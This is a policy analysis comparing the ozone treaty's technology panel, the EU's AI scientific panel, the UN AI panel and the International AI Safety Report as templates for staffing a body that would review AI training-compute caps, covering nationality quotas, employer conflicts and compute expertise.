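Fourteen of the 19 members of the foams committee appear to work for companies that make chemicals, foams or equipment. So do at least 13 of the 42 on the refrigeration committee, including staff of Daikin, Carrier, Trane and Haier. The lists are less diverse than they look because some members listed under different countries share an employer. The foams committee has two people from the chemical company Huntsman, listed under Belgium and Singapore, and two from the insulation maker Kingspan, listed under the United Kingdom and Turkey. Google DeepMind in London and Google in California could likewise fill two national places on a compute body. A limit on members per employer, counting companies with the same parent as one employer, would prevent this.

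Governments accept the arrangement because industry has information they need. Industry also has reasons to slant that information, and the treaty's exemptions for essential uses show how the committees deal with this. Under these exemptions, a government can ask to keep producing a banned chemical if health, safety or the functioning of society requires it and no feasible alternative exists. The first requests for halons came in 1993 and 1994. The committee on halons found that alternatives existed for almost all the uses, and that no applicant had shown that recycled stocks were insufficient. Governments turned the requests down.

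The question is now coming back because aircraft still rely on halon 1301 to put out engine and cargo hold fires, and the fire suppression committee expects recycled supplies to run out around 2035, give or take four years. The International Civil Aviation Organization has dropped a rule against using the gas in the cargo holds of new aircraft designs. Airline and aircraft industry representatives have told the committee that they intend to seek new production to secure supplies for at least 60 years. One of the committee's co-chairs works for Collins Aerospace, and another member works for the aircraft maker Embraer. Even so, the committee said it was reporting the industry's plans without endorsing them, and that its findings from the 1990s remain valid in the near term. In this one case, experts from an industry gave it an answer it would not have wanted.

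A sceptic could point to another chapter of the same report, where TEAP discusses a European proposal to restrict PFAS, a large family of long-lasting fluorinated chemicals. TEAP warns that a broad definition of PFAS could lead to a ban on useful substitutes and keep older, more harmful chemicals in use. It may well be right, since one of the substitutes at risk is the leading replacement for halons on aircraft. But many committee members work for companies that make or use fluorinated chemicals, and a broad ban would cost those companies money. Readers outside the industry cannot easily tell how much of the warning reflects evidence and how much reflects the choice of experts.

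The conflict-of-interest rules in *Decision XXIV/8* rely mainly on disclosure, and they apply to academics and officials as well as company staff. Members declare their jobs, shares, patents, grants and advice to governments every year, and report any change within 30 days. The Ozone Secretariat publishes the declarations. A conflict exists if a reasonable person would think that an interest significantly impairs the member's objectivity or gives someone an unfair advantage. A strong opinion alone doesn't count as a conflict. A member with a conflict may lose the right to decide on the subject, or to discuss it at all. If consultation fails to settle a dispute over a panel member, exclusion requires the votes of three-quarters of the other members.

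TEAP's rules on secrecy would matter more for AI. A member may withhold details of an interest to protect commercial secrets, but must say so and stay out of discussions and decisions on related topics. A researcher working on an unpublished training method would probably have to use this exception, and would then miss the discussions where that knowledge was most useful. However, members excluded because of a conflict may still answer the panel's questions. A compute body could question laboratory staff on the same terms without letting them decide the estimate. The European Union's scientific panel on AI excludes company staff altogether.

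### Where the comparison breaks down

Manufacturers can test a substitute for an ozone-depleting chemical and then sell it. Most pressurised inhalers, for instance, use the propellant HFC-134a. An alternative, HFC-152a, has about a tenth of its carbon footprint. The first inhaler with a less-warming propellant is already on sale in the United Kingdom. TEAP counts at least ten companies working on such inhalers, including three in India and one in Bangladesh, but warns that small manufacturers may not be able to afford to switch.

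A company with a good substitute therefore has a strong reason to tell TEAP about it, because tighter limits on the old chemical bring it customers. AI developers have the opposite incentive. If a company reveals that it can train the same model with a fifth of the compute, it gives competitors a valuable idea and the review body a reason to lower the cap. A laboratory's staff on a compute body would therefore usually lose by sharing what they know.

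Atmospheric measurements also provide a check on what companies and governments report. The fire suppression committee compares its model of halon emissions with measurements of the gas in the air, and the two agree well up to 2024. Similar research has found unexplained methyl bromide emissions of 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year in China. An unreported efficiency gain leaves no such trace, so a compute body would have to look for it indirectly, in the performance of released models or in what developers' employees were willing to say.

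Finally, the ozone treaty pays developing countries to comply. Its Multilateral Fund covers the agreed extra costs of converting their factories, and the 2007 adjustment came with a promise that this funding would be stable and sufficient. TEAP estimates that the fund needs between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion for 2027–2029, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, says governments are due to negotiate the amount in November 2026. Developing countries therefore have a direct financial interest in who sits on the panel, and they receive compensation when its advice leads to tighter limits. A lower compute cap has no obvious equivalent to this compensation. A developer that has to abandon a training run has no factory to convert, and a country without large developers would have little to claim for, unless the treaty funded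 something else, such as access to the models that remain lawful.

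## The European Union's scientific panel on AI

The European Union (EU) has a scientific panel on AI that combines nationality quotas with advice on training compute. The European Commission, the EU's executive, appointed sixty experts to the panel under the AI Act on 1 June 2026. They advise on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The panel's subject is close to that of a compute review body, but it serves a bloc whose members already share a court and a parliament, and it has no power to stop a training run.

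### Advice and alerts

The panel works mainly for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the developers of these models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), members help design tests of what models can do, advise on which models pose "systemic risk", and assist national authorities that ask for help. The Commission can also appoint individual members to evaluate a model.

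Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". It is presumed to have them if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, though the developer can try to rebut this. A model above this threshold is still legal, but its developer must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the number of registered users. These designations matter more as training becomes more efficient. For example, Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-V3 took less than a third of the threshold compute, so the presumption would not apply to it.

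If panel members suspect that a model like this is as capable as those above the line, or that it poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". This takes a majority of all members, or 31 votes on a full panel. The draft regulation required a larger majority, which the Future of Life Institute's *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) criticised as unnecessarily high. The AI Office has two weeks to process an alert. It can then ask the developer for documents, evaluate the model or request changes.

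The panel cannot change the 10²⁵ figure. Under Article 51 of the Act, the Commission must amend it when developments such as algorithmic improvements make this necessary, and the panel is an obvious source of advice. An efficiency estimate therefore already has a possible use in European law. A mistaken estimate would mean some extra testing and paperwork for a developer, whereas under a cap it could block the developer's model altogether.

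### The rules on membership

The rules on who may sit on the panel are in Article 3 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). They cover the 27 EU states and also Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which belong to the European Economic Area (EEA) but not to the EU:

- Each of these states has at least one and at most three members, counted by nationality.
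- Nationals of these states make up at least four-fifths of the panel.
- The Commission ensures gender balance "to the extent possible", and must prefer the under-represented gender when it chooses between two equally qualified candidates.

On a panel of sixty, the national minimum takes thirty seats and the four-fifths rule reserves another eighteen for Europeans. That leaves at most twelve for the rest of the world. The regulation doesn't limit how many of those twelve can share a nationality, while the UN's AI panel allows only two members of any nationality.

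The four-fifths rule has no exceptions, but the national minimum applies only if a country has an applicant who meets the published criteria and the Commission can still achieve "sufficiently comprehensive coverage of relevant areas of expertise". Suppose one seat is left, nobody on the panel can check a compute estimate, and Malta's only qualified applicant specializes in discrimination law. The Commission could give the seat to a French engineer who can check estimates and leave Malta without a member.

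A compute body would benefit from a similar proviso, because it protects the technical work while keeping the national minimum. However, someone would have to decide when coverage is sufficient. The Commission does this in the EU, but parties to a treaty might not trust any single institution to decide when their nationals can be left out.

The version of the rule that the Future of Life Institute endorsed in November 2024 had no exception for expertise. In the same consultation, the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee's *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024) asked the Commission to allow for scarce skills that may exist only in certain regions. The committee, part of a professional society for computing, was concerned about the maximum of three per country. It is unclear whether the exception in the final regulation applies to the maximum too. Article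 3 attaches it to the whole phrase "at least one and no more than three", but the preamble limits each country to three "in any event".

The gender rule sets balance as an aim and uses it as a tie-break between equally qualified candidates. The Commission has a lot of freedom in applying the rule, since there is no obvious way to tell whether a cybersecurity engineer and an economist are equally qualified.

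Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, reports that member states pressed the Commission to include the national quotas. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament who worked on the Act, doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could supply someone ready for the job. He would have preferred no national quotas, and urged the Commission to use the expertise exception. The Future of Life Institute supported the national minimum as fair to member states, but valued the seats for other countries because expertise on AI risks is scarce everywhere.

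### Who got the seats

The European Commission publishes the members' names and nationalities. By this list, 49 members are EU or EEA nationals and 11 are not.

| Nationality | Members |
|---|---|
| Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden (three each) | 21 |
| Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania (two each) | 12 |
| The other 14 EU states, Iceland, Norway (one each) | 16 |
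| Canada, United Kingdom, United States (two each) | 6 |
| Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland, Ukraine (one each) | 5 |

Of the thirty states with a guaranteed minimum, only Liechtenstein has no member. It has about 40,000 inhabitants and may have had no qualified applicant. Malta, Cyprus, Luxembourg and Iceland all have a member.

Seven countries reached the maximum of three seats, and the Commission filled eleven of the twelve seats open to the rest of the world. Hundreds of people had applied, so the upper limits may have constrained the choice as much as the national minimum did. The United States, the United Kingdom and China, where most compute and efficiency specialists reportedly work, together have five seats, or 8% of the panel.

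The Commission says it applied the gender preference between equally qualified candidates, but gives no figure for the share of women alongside the list.

### Passports and workplaces

A member's nationality often does not indicate where they work. The University of Cambridge's *Centre for the Future of Intelligence AI panel members announced* names three members who work at a single research centre: Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who chairs the panel, José Hernández-Orallo and Lorenzo Pacchiardi. The Commission lists them under Ireland, Spain and Italy.

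ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, gives the employers of ten members, including Hernández-Orallo. The Cambridge announcement adds two more, and three other announcements add one each: those from the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco (CAIS (2026)), the Medical University of Vienna (MedUni Vienna's *Matthias Samwald appointed to the EU AI Act’s scientific panel* (2026)) and an Italian news site (Key4biz's *I nuovi esperti UE per governare l’AI*). Of these fifteen members, eight work outside the country under which the Commission lists them.

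| Member | Listed under | Employer | Employer's location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alessandro Abate | Italy | University of Oxford | United Kingdom |
| Lorenzo Pacchiardi | Italy | University of Cambridge | United Kingdom |
| José Hernández-Orallo | Spain | University of Cambridge | United Kingdom |
| Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh | Ireland | University of Cambridge | United Kingdom |
| Mantas Mazeika | Lithuania | Center for AI Safety | United States |
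| Sahar Abdelnabi | Egypt | ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Max Planck Institute | Germany |
| Maksym Andriushchenko | Ukraine | ELLIS Institute Tübingen, Max Planck Institute | Germany |
| Zhijing Jin | China | University of Toronto, Max Planck Institute | Canada, Germany |

If the Commission counted these eight by workplace, the panel would miss its four-fifths quota. Five EU citizens at British and American institutions would no longer count as European, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko would start to count, and Jin would count as half. The European total would fall from 49 to 46.5, below the required 48. This assumes that the other 45 members work where the Commission lists them. Some surely don't, and they could move the total in either direction. The fifteen are also not a random sample, because they depend on which institutions chose to announce an appointment.

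The pattern at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems is the reverse of Cambridge's. Its three panel members are the Egyptian, the Ukrainian and the Chinese national, who hold three of the eleven non-European seats but work wholly or partly in Germany. The Chinese member, the only one on the panel, works in Toronto and Germany. A seat for a Chinese citizen would therefore not guarantee daily experience of Huawei's chips, and a compute body that needed that experience would have to ask for it specifically.

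Counting by nationality also partly answers Zenner's worry about small countries. Lithuania has fewer than three million people but has two members, one of whom works at a well-known American research organisation. As with IPCC authors from the global south, more people qualify by passport than by workplace. Estimating compute rarely depends on local knowledge, so this widens the choice of members with little loss of technical quality. It is less clear whether a government feels represented by a citizen who works abroad. Members are not delegates, because Article 68 of the Act bars them from taking instructions from anyone, but ELLIS presents each of its ten as "representing" a country, with a flag beside the name.

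The nationality rules also allow several members to come from one institution. The panel includes three current staff of the Cambridge centre and, according to the University of Cambridge, two former members, Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto. The five are listed under five countries. A limit on members per employer would have applied to the three current staff but not to the two former members.

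### How much compute expertise

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to prove expertise in at least one of eight areas. One is "compute measurements and thresholds", which includes measuring training compute and verifying developers' claims. The list of areas does not mention algorithmic efficiency, although it includes forecasting AI capabilities under model evaluation. Someone could therefore qualify as a compute expert without ever having estimated an efficiency gain. Other areas include cyberattacks and risks to fundamental rights. Walter Quattrociocchi, the only one of the three Italian members who lives and works in Italy, has spent years studying how information and disinformation spread online.

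At least one member, Marius Hobbhahn (listed under Germany), is clearly a specialist. He co-wrote *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022), which estimated the training compute of more than a hundred AI systems. Yoshua Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Miles Brundage co-wrote *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which is mainly about policy. Other members may have relevant publications, but the panel includes none of the 24 authors counted earlier from five works on compute and efficiency.

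A panel of sixty can manage with few specialists because small teams do much of the work. For each task, the Commission can consult the chair and appoint a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors. It considers their expertise, availability, conflicts of interest and any security concerns, but has no duty to balance nationalities. This comes close to a two-tier design, in which a small group chosen for skill produces the estimates and a larger balanced group reviews them. But if only three members understood compute, the team might need all three, and nobody else on the panel could check their result.

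Confidentiality makes such checks harder still. If a third of the members agree, the rapporteur can ask the AI Office to obtain unpublished documents from a developer. The AI Office can refuse, and if it agrees, only the rapporteur and contributors may read the documents. The panel might then have to vote on an alert based on a developer's compute records that 57 of its 60 members had never seen. A compute body with the same rule could have this problem every time it reviewed the cap. Governments might be less reassured by having a national on the panel who could not examine the evidence.

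### The cost of independence

During their term, members may not work for any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission's call also required applicants to meet this condition when they applied. "Provider" is a broad term that includes the leading laboratories but also, for example, a small firm that develops and sells recruitment software using AI.

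Applied to a compute body, this rule would exclude all laboratory staff, including seven of the 24 authors in the earlier count. It could also exclude independent evaluators, some of whom have contracts to test developers' models.

The rules are more lenient about research funding. Applicants must declare jobs, consultancies, unpaid posts and research support from the past five years, along with current investments, but a past grant does not automatically disqualify them. The rules could be hard to apply in a case like the 6x efficiency estimate, which Google DeepMind paid for. A personal contract with Google DeepMind could have barred the estimate's three Epoch AI authors from the panel, but it is less clear whether a contract signed only by Epoch AI would have done so.

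The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, wanted stricter rules. It argued that AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators, and that the Commission had to eliminate such conflicts of interest because it could not manage them. ICCL's *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) also warned that developers would win in court if the panel was not objectively impartial, and cited an EU pharmaceuticals case from March 2024. Developers forced to cancel training runs would have an even stronger motive to sue. ICCL's *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024) quotes the draft regulation as barring "financial or other interests" in a provider. The final version bars employment and certain contracts, and relies on disclosure for the rest.

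ICCL expected no difficulty finding excellent experts without conflicts. That may be true for sixty seats spread over eight areas, but it is more doubtful for efficiency, a field that may have a few dozen people in total. Zenner thought the best people often have some connection to industry, which he considered acceptable as long as enough members had none and the panel was impartial as a group.

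Former laboratory employees can join, which reduces the loss. Brundage and another member, Jacob Hilton, both used to work at OpenAI. But such members' knowledge of training methods quickly goes out of date. Even if efficiency rises only 3x a year, the methods an engineer knew when leaving a laboratory two years ago need nine times as much compute as today's for the same result.

The panel can also question people who are not allowed to join it. If at least three members ask, the chair can request a hearing with companies and other interested parties. The Commission must publish who took part and what the hearing concluded, so a laboratory employee is unlikely to explain a secret training method at one. Confidential document requests are better suited to compute figures, but they don't let the panel ask follow-up questions. The ozone panel lets members with a conflict of interest answer questions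 but not decide, and this practice would fill the gap if the answers stayed confidential.

Along with the panel, the Commission appointed a separate Advisory Forum with members from companies, universities and civil society, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). ICCL had suggested using the forum for experts with conflicts of interest if the Commission ever ran short of independent ones.

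### The first months

The European Commission began looking for members on 16 June 2025 with *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* (2025), and announced the names almost a year later. Members serve for two years. If one leaves early, the Commission can choose a replacement from a reserve list of qualified applicants. The Future of Life Institute objected that this would restrict access to the most current expertise, and preferred a new call for each vacancy. For a compute body with frequent deadlines, a reserve specialist with slightly dated knowledge would usually be better than a long vacancy.

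Members receive pay when they serve as rapporteur or contributor on a task the AI Office has requested. The regulation provides no pay for alerts they prepare on their own initiative, though alerts are the panel's main way to raise a risk the AI Office has not asked about. A compute body that wanted its members to report unexpected efficiency gains would be wise to pay them for those reports.

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which models escaped control, how well people can monitor what models do, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to develop better AI systems. Recursive self-improvement could make efficiency rise faster than estimates based on past models suggest. The Commission has named the topics but no conclusions, and its page on the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, mentions no opinion or alert. The panel may still have issued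 an alert, because the regulation lists opinions and recommendations among the documents to be published, but not alerts. There is not yet enough public evidence to tell whether the panel's national balance makes governments or developers more willing to accept its advice.

The panel also depends on the AI Office, which has limited staff and has held its legal powers for only a few months. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports that the EU could enforce its rules on these models only from August 2026 and has since sent companies more than thirty requests for information. The office employs around 125 people, which Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, considers far too few.

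Even a well-staffed office needs access to the models. US export control orders made the EU wait months to test Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, and an EU official said this could happen again. A compute body would face the same delay if it had to run its own tests to measure an efficiency gain and the developer's home government held up access.

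## The UN scientific panel on AI and the International AI Safety Report

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, leads two international assessments of AI that recruit differently. He co-chairs the United Nations (UN) Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which limits how many of its forty members can share a nationality and aims for gender balance. He also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, for which governments nominate advisers and a separate group of researchers writes the text. Neither project binds anyone, so governments risk little by supporting it. But both published in 2026 on the same technology, which allows a closer comparison than the climate and ozone bodies do.

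### Forty seats

The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 without a vote. According to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI*, the panel aims to be for AI what the IPCC is for global warming. Governments have less control over it than over the IPCC, because nobody outside the panel has to approve its findings.

An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. Two UN agencies and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, as the Secretary-General, António Guterres, explained in *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. He then recommended forty of them to the General Assembly. The United Nations' *FAQ* lists outstanding expertise in AI or a related field as the first criterion, followed by a mix of disciplines, geographical and gender balance, and the inclusion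 of developing countries. Gender balance is an aim with no numerical target, and the forty comprised 19 women and 21 men. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, such as a university or company.

The United States, China and the United Kingdom, where most specialists reportedly work, can therefore hold at most six of the forty seats, or 15%. They hold five, because the United Kingdom has only one. The seats are spread more widely than the limit of two members per country requires. Twenty countries with two members each would have satisfied it, but the members come from 37 countries, and only the United States, China and Germany have two.

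Guterres was able to spread the seats because he had 65 applicants for each one and took a very broad view of relevant expertise. The members include a philosopher, a physicist who studies space radiation and the journalist Maria Ressa, the other co-chair. A compute review body would have far fewer suitable candidates to choose from.

The United Nations' *Panel Members* gives a short official biography of each member, and none mentions estimating training compute or algorithmic efficiency. The biographies are only a few lines long, so this means that nobody is on the panel chiefly for such work, though members may have published on it. Bengio, for example, has co-written a policy paper on compute. None of the 24 authors counted earlier from five works on compute and efficiency is a member. Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud and designed its architecture, and Leslie Teo, who leads the development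 of a large language model for Southeast Asia, probably know a good deal about what training costs in practice. They might learn fairly quickly to check an estimate.

The nationality limit did not keep specialists out, since Guterres could have given them all six seats open to the three countries. The five members from those countries instead include Vipin Kumar, who applies AI to scientific discovery, the computational linguist Martha Palmer, and Sonia Livingstone, an expert on children's rights online. These are sensible choices for a panel that covers all of AI. A compute body with the same limit could choose differently, but it would have to decide in advance to reserve the scarce seats for specialists.

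As on the EU's scientific panel, passports and workplaces give different pictures:

| Country | Members by nationality | Members by workplace |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2 | At least 7 |
| China | 2 | At least 1 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 2 |

The American figure leaves out Ressa, who is also a professor at Columbia University. The Chinese figure is uncertain because Haitao Song's biography gives no employer. By workplace, the three countries have at least ten members, or a quarter of the panel, instead of an eighth. If the limit of two per country applied to workplaces, at least five of the seven people at American institutions would have to leave. The seven include the panel's only members from Senegal, Iran, Latvia, Italy and Saint Kitts and Nevis, so a stricter geographic rule could reduce the number of nationalities on the panel.

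The UN panel includes employees of AI companies, whereas the EU's panel excludes anyone employed by an AI provider. Joëlle Barral works for Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel for Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse for Microsoft and Silvio Savarese for Salesforce. Members must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. A compute body with this rule could appoint the laboratory staff who know most about efficiency, but it would also need to specify what happens after someone discloses an interest. Disclosure alone would be unlikely to satisfy other governments if, for example, a Google DeepMind employee helped set a cap on Google's training runs.

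### What the panel's first report covers

The panel first met in March 2026 and finished its report in about three months, after one three-day meeting in person and more than sixty meetings online. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) credits three people from the UN's university with editing and drafting support. It also lists nine rapporteurs from UN bodies. The drafting staff answered to the panel on matters of substance. The panel's forty members had other jobs and evidently needed help to write the report this quickly. A balanced compute review body would probably need help too, and governments would then want to know who drafted its reports as well as who its members were.

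The report's findings cover seven fields, from AI science to human rights, the economy and child safety. Its findings on compute are mainly about who owns it. The panel repeats Pilz and colleagues' shares for the United States and China, but doesn't mention how small a part of the world's total their dataset covers. The summary describes these as shares of the top 500 AI supercomputers, but the text under one chart refers to "close to 75% of global artificial intelligence compute capacity". The omission does little harm here because Epoch AI's later data gave a similar American share. A specialist would have been more likely to keep the qualification, which could matter if a cap depended on these figures.

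The panel credits the United States with 59 notable AI models in 2025 and China with 35, but the Stanford HAI index it cites counts 50 and 30. The panel doesn't explain the difference. Epoch AI may have added models to the underlying list after Stanford HAI used it.

Epoch AI is also the source for three of the report's six figures. These three show test scores, the pace of AI progress, and the spending and revenue of AI companies. Members from 37 countries depended on one American organisation for much of their quantitative evidence. The IPCC's mitigation authors had the same problem with their scenario database. This dependence is hard for the UN panel to avoid because its mandate is to synthesise existing research, not to produce its own.

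The panel reproduces Epoch AI's finding that a combined index of AI capability has risen by 15.3 points a year since April 2024, up from 8.1 points a year before that. It gives no figure for algorithmic efficiency, and the index cannot replace one because it rises both when developers use more compute and when they use it more efficiently.

Estimates of efficiency gains, ranging from 3x to 60x a year, were already public by December 2025, so the panel had material to summarise. But its omission of them is weak evidence about the effect of balance rules, because a panel of forty compute specialists with the same mandate might also have left efficiency out to make room for deepfakes and school tutoring. The fairer criticism is of the mandate's breadth, since a panel that has to cover everything from crop forecasts to loss of control has little space for any one measurement and little reason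 to appoint someone who can make it.

The panel could still take up the subject. It can issue thematic briefs between annual reports, form working groups and consult outside experts informally. So far it has suggested briefs on topics such as the environment, child safety and governance instruments. Mila, the AI institute in Montreal that Bengio founded, says the next annual report will inform a UN meeting in New York in May 2027. A yearly report would be too slow for a cap that changed every few months, but a standing working group on efficiency could publish more often.

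### The vote of 12 February 2026

UN members usually approve appointments like these without a vote, but the United States asked for one on 12 February 2026. The General Assembly appointed the panel's forty members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The official UN summary, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, records the reasons several countries gave.

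The United States called the panel and the UN's related dialogue on AI governance "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It wanted the UN to focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Its representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted", but the reasons she gave concerned the UN's role rather than the panel's membership, and the United States already had two nationals on the list, the most any country could have. A month earlier, the US government had announced that it would leave the IPCC.

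Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. It recalled the bloc's demand for "the fair inclusion of developing countries" in shaping how the world governs AI, and regretted the call for a vote. China said separately that the panel should make capacity-building a core issue and reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. Mexico praised the balance of disciplines, regions and levels of technological development among the members. These statements support the claim that balance helps a body win acceptance, although the countries that made them had already wanted the panel.

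The United Kingdom put more weight on procedure. Its representative said the panel's legitimacy would depend on trust in its independence, scientific rigour and ability to reflect diverse perspectives. He urged the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish the rules. This is good advice for a compute body, because specialists' estimates of efficiency differ so widely that a government would need to know whether the body had averaged them, voted or followed its chair.

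Ukraine supported the panel's creation but had "serious reservations" about the expert nominated by Russia. Its representative said this person had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, which could create a conflict of interest. The only Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank, according to his official biography. Because the Assembly voted on the list as a whole, Ukraine could withhold its support from one member only by withholding it from all forty. Separate votes would solve that problem but would let rival states vote against each other's nationals individually.

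The United States rejected the panel's mandate, so its vote is not evidence that balance failed. The vote does show that near-equal numbers of women and men, members from 37 countries and two seats for the United States were not enough to win the consent of the state with the most compute and, as far as anyone can tell, the most specialists. Testing whether balance wins consent would require a state that accepted the mandate and then judged the members. Ukraine comes closest, and its complaint was about a member's employer, not about regions or gender.

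At least 81 of the 117 votes in favour came from countries with no national on the panel, since only 37 countries have a national there and one of them voted against. Governments evidently don't always need a compatriot on a body to support it. But 72 of the UN's 193 members cast no vote, and the panel can't restrict anyone's training runs. A country with its own AI developers might care much more about who sat on a body that could lower a cap.

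### Advisers and writers

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom, and its second edition appeared in February 2026. It is the clearest working example in AI of a two-tier design. Governments and international organisations each nominate one member of an Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio and colleagues state that this panel gave "technical feedback only" and that the writers jointly had full discretion over the content. The chair has ultimate responsibility for the report.

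Thirty-three people wrote the second edition. The table sorts them by the location of the employer given in the report.

| Employer's location | Writers | Employers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | Stanford (2), Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, Harvard, Iowa State, MIT, Princeton, Stony Brook, Carnegie Endowment, Epoch AI |
| United Kingdom | 11 | Oxford (2), Forethought (2), Cambridge, Advanced Research and Invention Agency, Alan Turing Institute, Apollo Research, Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Demos, GovAI |
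| Canada | 2 | Mila, University of Toronto |
| France | 2 | Inria, SaferAI |
| Germany | 2 | ELLIS Institute Tübingen, KIRA Center |
| China | 1 | Concordia AI |
| Netherlands | 1 | Maastricht University |
| None or unclear | 3 | Two independent writers, Telic Research |

Employers in the United States, the United Kingdom and China account for 23 of the International AI Safety Report's 33 writers, or 70%. Nationals of those three countries can together hold at most 15% of the seats on the UN panel. The first figure is based on employers and the second on nationality, and the writers may well have varied nationalities. Even so, none of the employers whose location is clear is in Africa, Latin America or India.

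The advisers come from a much wider range of countries. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first edition, lists nominees of thirty governments, including those of Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Chile, Indonesia and the Philippines. The American nominee was Saif M. Khan of the US Department of Commerce. The second edition lists the other 29 countries but not the United States, without giving a reason. As with the IPCC, the country's experts still took part, and American researchers remained the joint largest group of writers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the companies that reviewed the draft.

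Company staff had a different role in the International AI Safety Report than they have at the UN. None of the report's 33 writers lists a leading AI developer as an employer. Instead, the developers commented on a draft, and the writers decided which comments to accept. A compute body could use the same arrangement to hear from developers without giving them a vote, but the developers would have a strong incentive to point out only the errors that made the cap too tight.

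### Who wrote about compute

The International AI Safety Report doesn't attribute passages to individual writers. Anson Ho of Epoch AI most likely wrote any passages on training compute or efficiency, since he led both the 2024 study with the estimate of 3x a year and the later one with the estimate of 6x. Girish Sastry, another of the report's writers, was the lead author of *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. The first edition's two writers from Epoch AI, Ho and Tamay Besiroglu, had co-written the 2024 study. The report has therefore always had at least one compute specialist among its writers, but it is uncertain whether the UN panel has one.

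If Ho did write on efficiency, he was summarising a small field in which he had produced two of the leading estimates. Mitigation modellers are in the same position when they assess scenarios for the IPCC. The usual protection is a reviewer who knows the subject and has no stake in the result, but such a reviewer was hard to find for the second edition. Its informal reviewers include Jean-Stanislas Denain, who co-wrote the 6x study with Ho, and Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch AI. Both are well qualified but not independent of Ho's work. Marius Hobbhahn, a compute specialist who works elsewhere, is also listed, but the list doesn't show which passages he read.

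The same names recur across the international bodies. Five of the UN panel's forty members have worked on the Safety Report:

- Bengio has chaired both editions.
- Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf were senior advisers to both.
- Hoda Heidari helped write the first edition.
- Balaraman Ravindran was India's nominee for the first edition.

Maksym Andriushchenko, who led a chapter of the second edition, and Bengio both sit on the EU's panel. Amandeep Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, represented the UN among the first edition's advisers. Organisers naturally invite people who have done the work well before, so a compute body that asked one of these panels for a second opinion on an estimate might hear from the same people who gave the first opinion.

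### What each design would offer a compute body

The main attraction of the UN design is that all forty members have the same standing. A computer scientist from Uganda is an author of the UN report, while a Kenyan official on the Safety Report's advisory panel may only comment on the text. Governments that have complained for decades about northern assessments will probably notice the difference. Gill told UN News (2026) that the UN report gives decision makers a shared scientific language. That claim is more credible because people from 37 countries agreed on the wording.

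Equal standing among members is a drawback when the body has to produce a number. Under the UN's nationality limit, a compute body could have six specialists from the three main countries, which might be enough for one team to produce an estimate and another to check it. The other 34 members would share responsibility for a figure that many of them could not test. The UN panel describes its report as a broad consensus and does not expect any member to endorse every point. That works for a survey of evidence, where members can accept wording they would not have chosen. But a cap requires a single rate, and 40 members who disagreed about it might settle on one simply because it was in the middle.

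In the Safety Report's design, the people who understand the measurements write about them, and governments see the draft before publication. The design also suits a small field, because Ho and a few colleagues can write the technical passages without a specialist from each of thirty countries. The advisers have no veto, so no government can hold up the text to protect its own companies, which is a considerable advantage for a body with frequent deadlines.

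The advisers' skills are the weak point. About half of the thirty national advisers to the first edition worked for a ministry, a government agency or a similar office, and most of the others were academics or worked in industry. Even capable advisers would need particular knowledge to find a fault in an efficiency estimate. Suppose the writers reported a gain of 6x a year. An adviser could ask which models the figure came from and learn that it rested on three families of LLaMA models. Only someone familiar with the method would think to ask for the result without one of the families, though leaving one out can decide whether a model like DeepSeek-V3 is lawful. Advisers who cannot ask that question give the writers political cover without checking their work.

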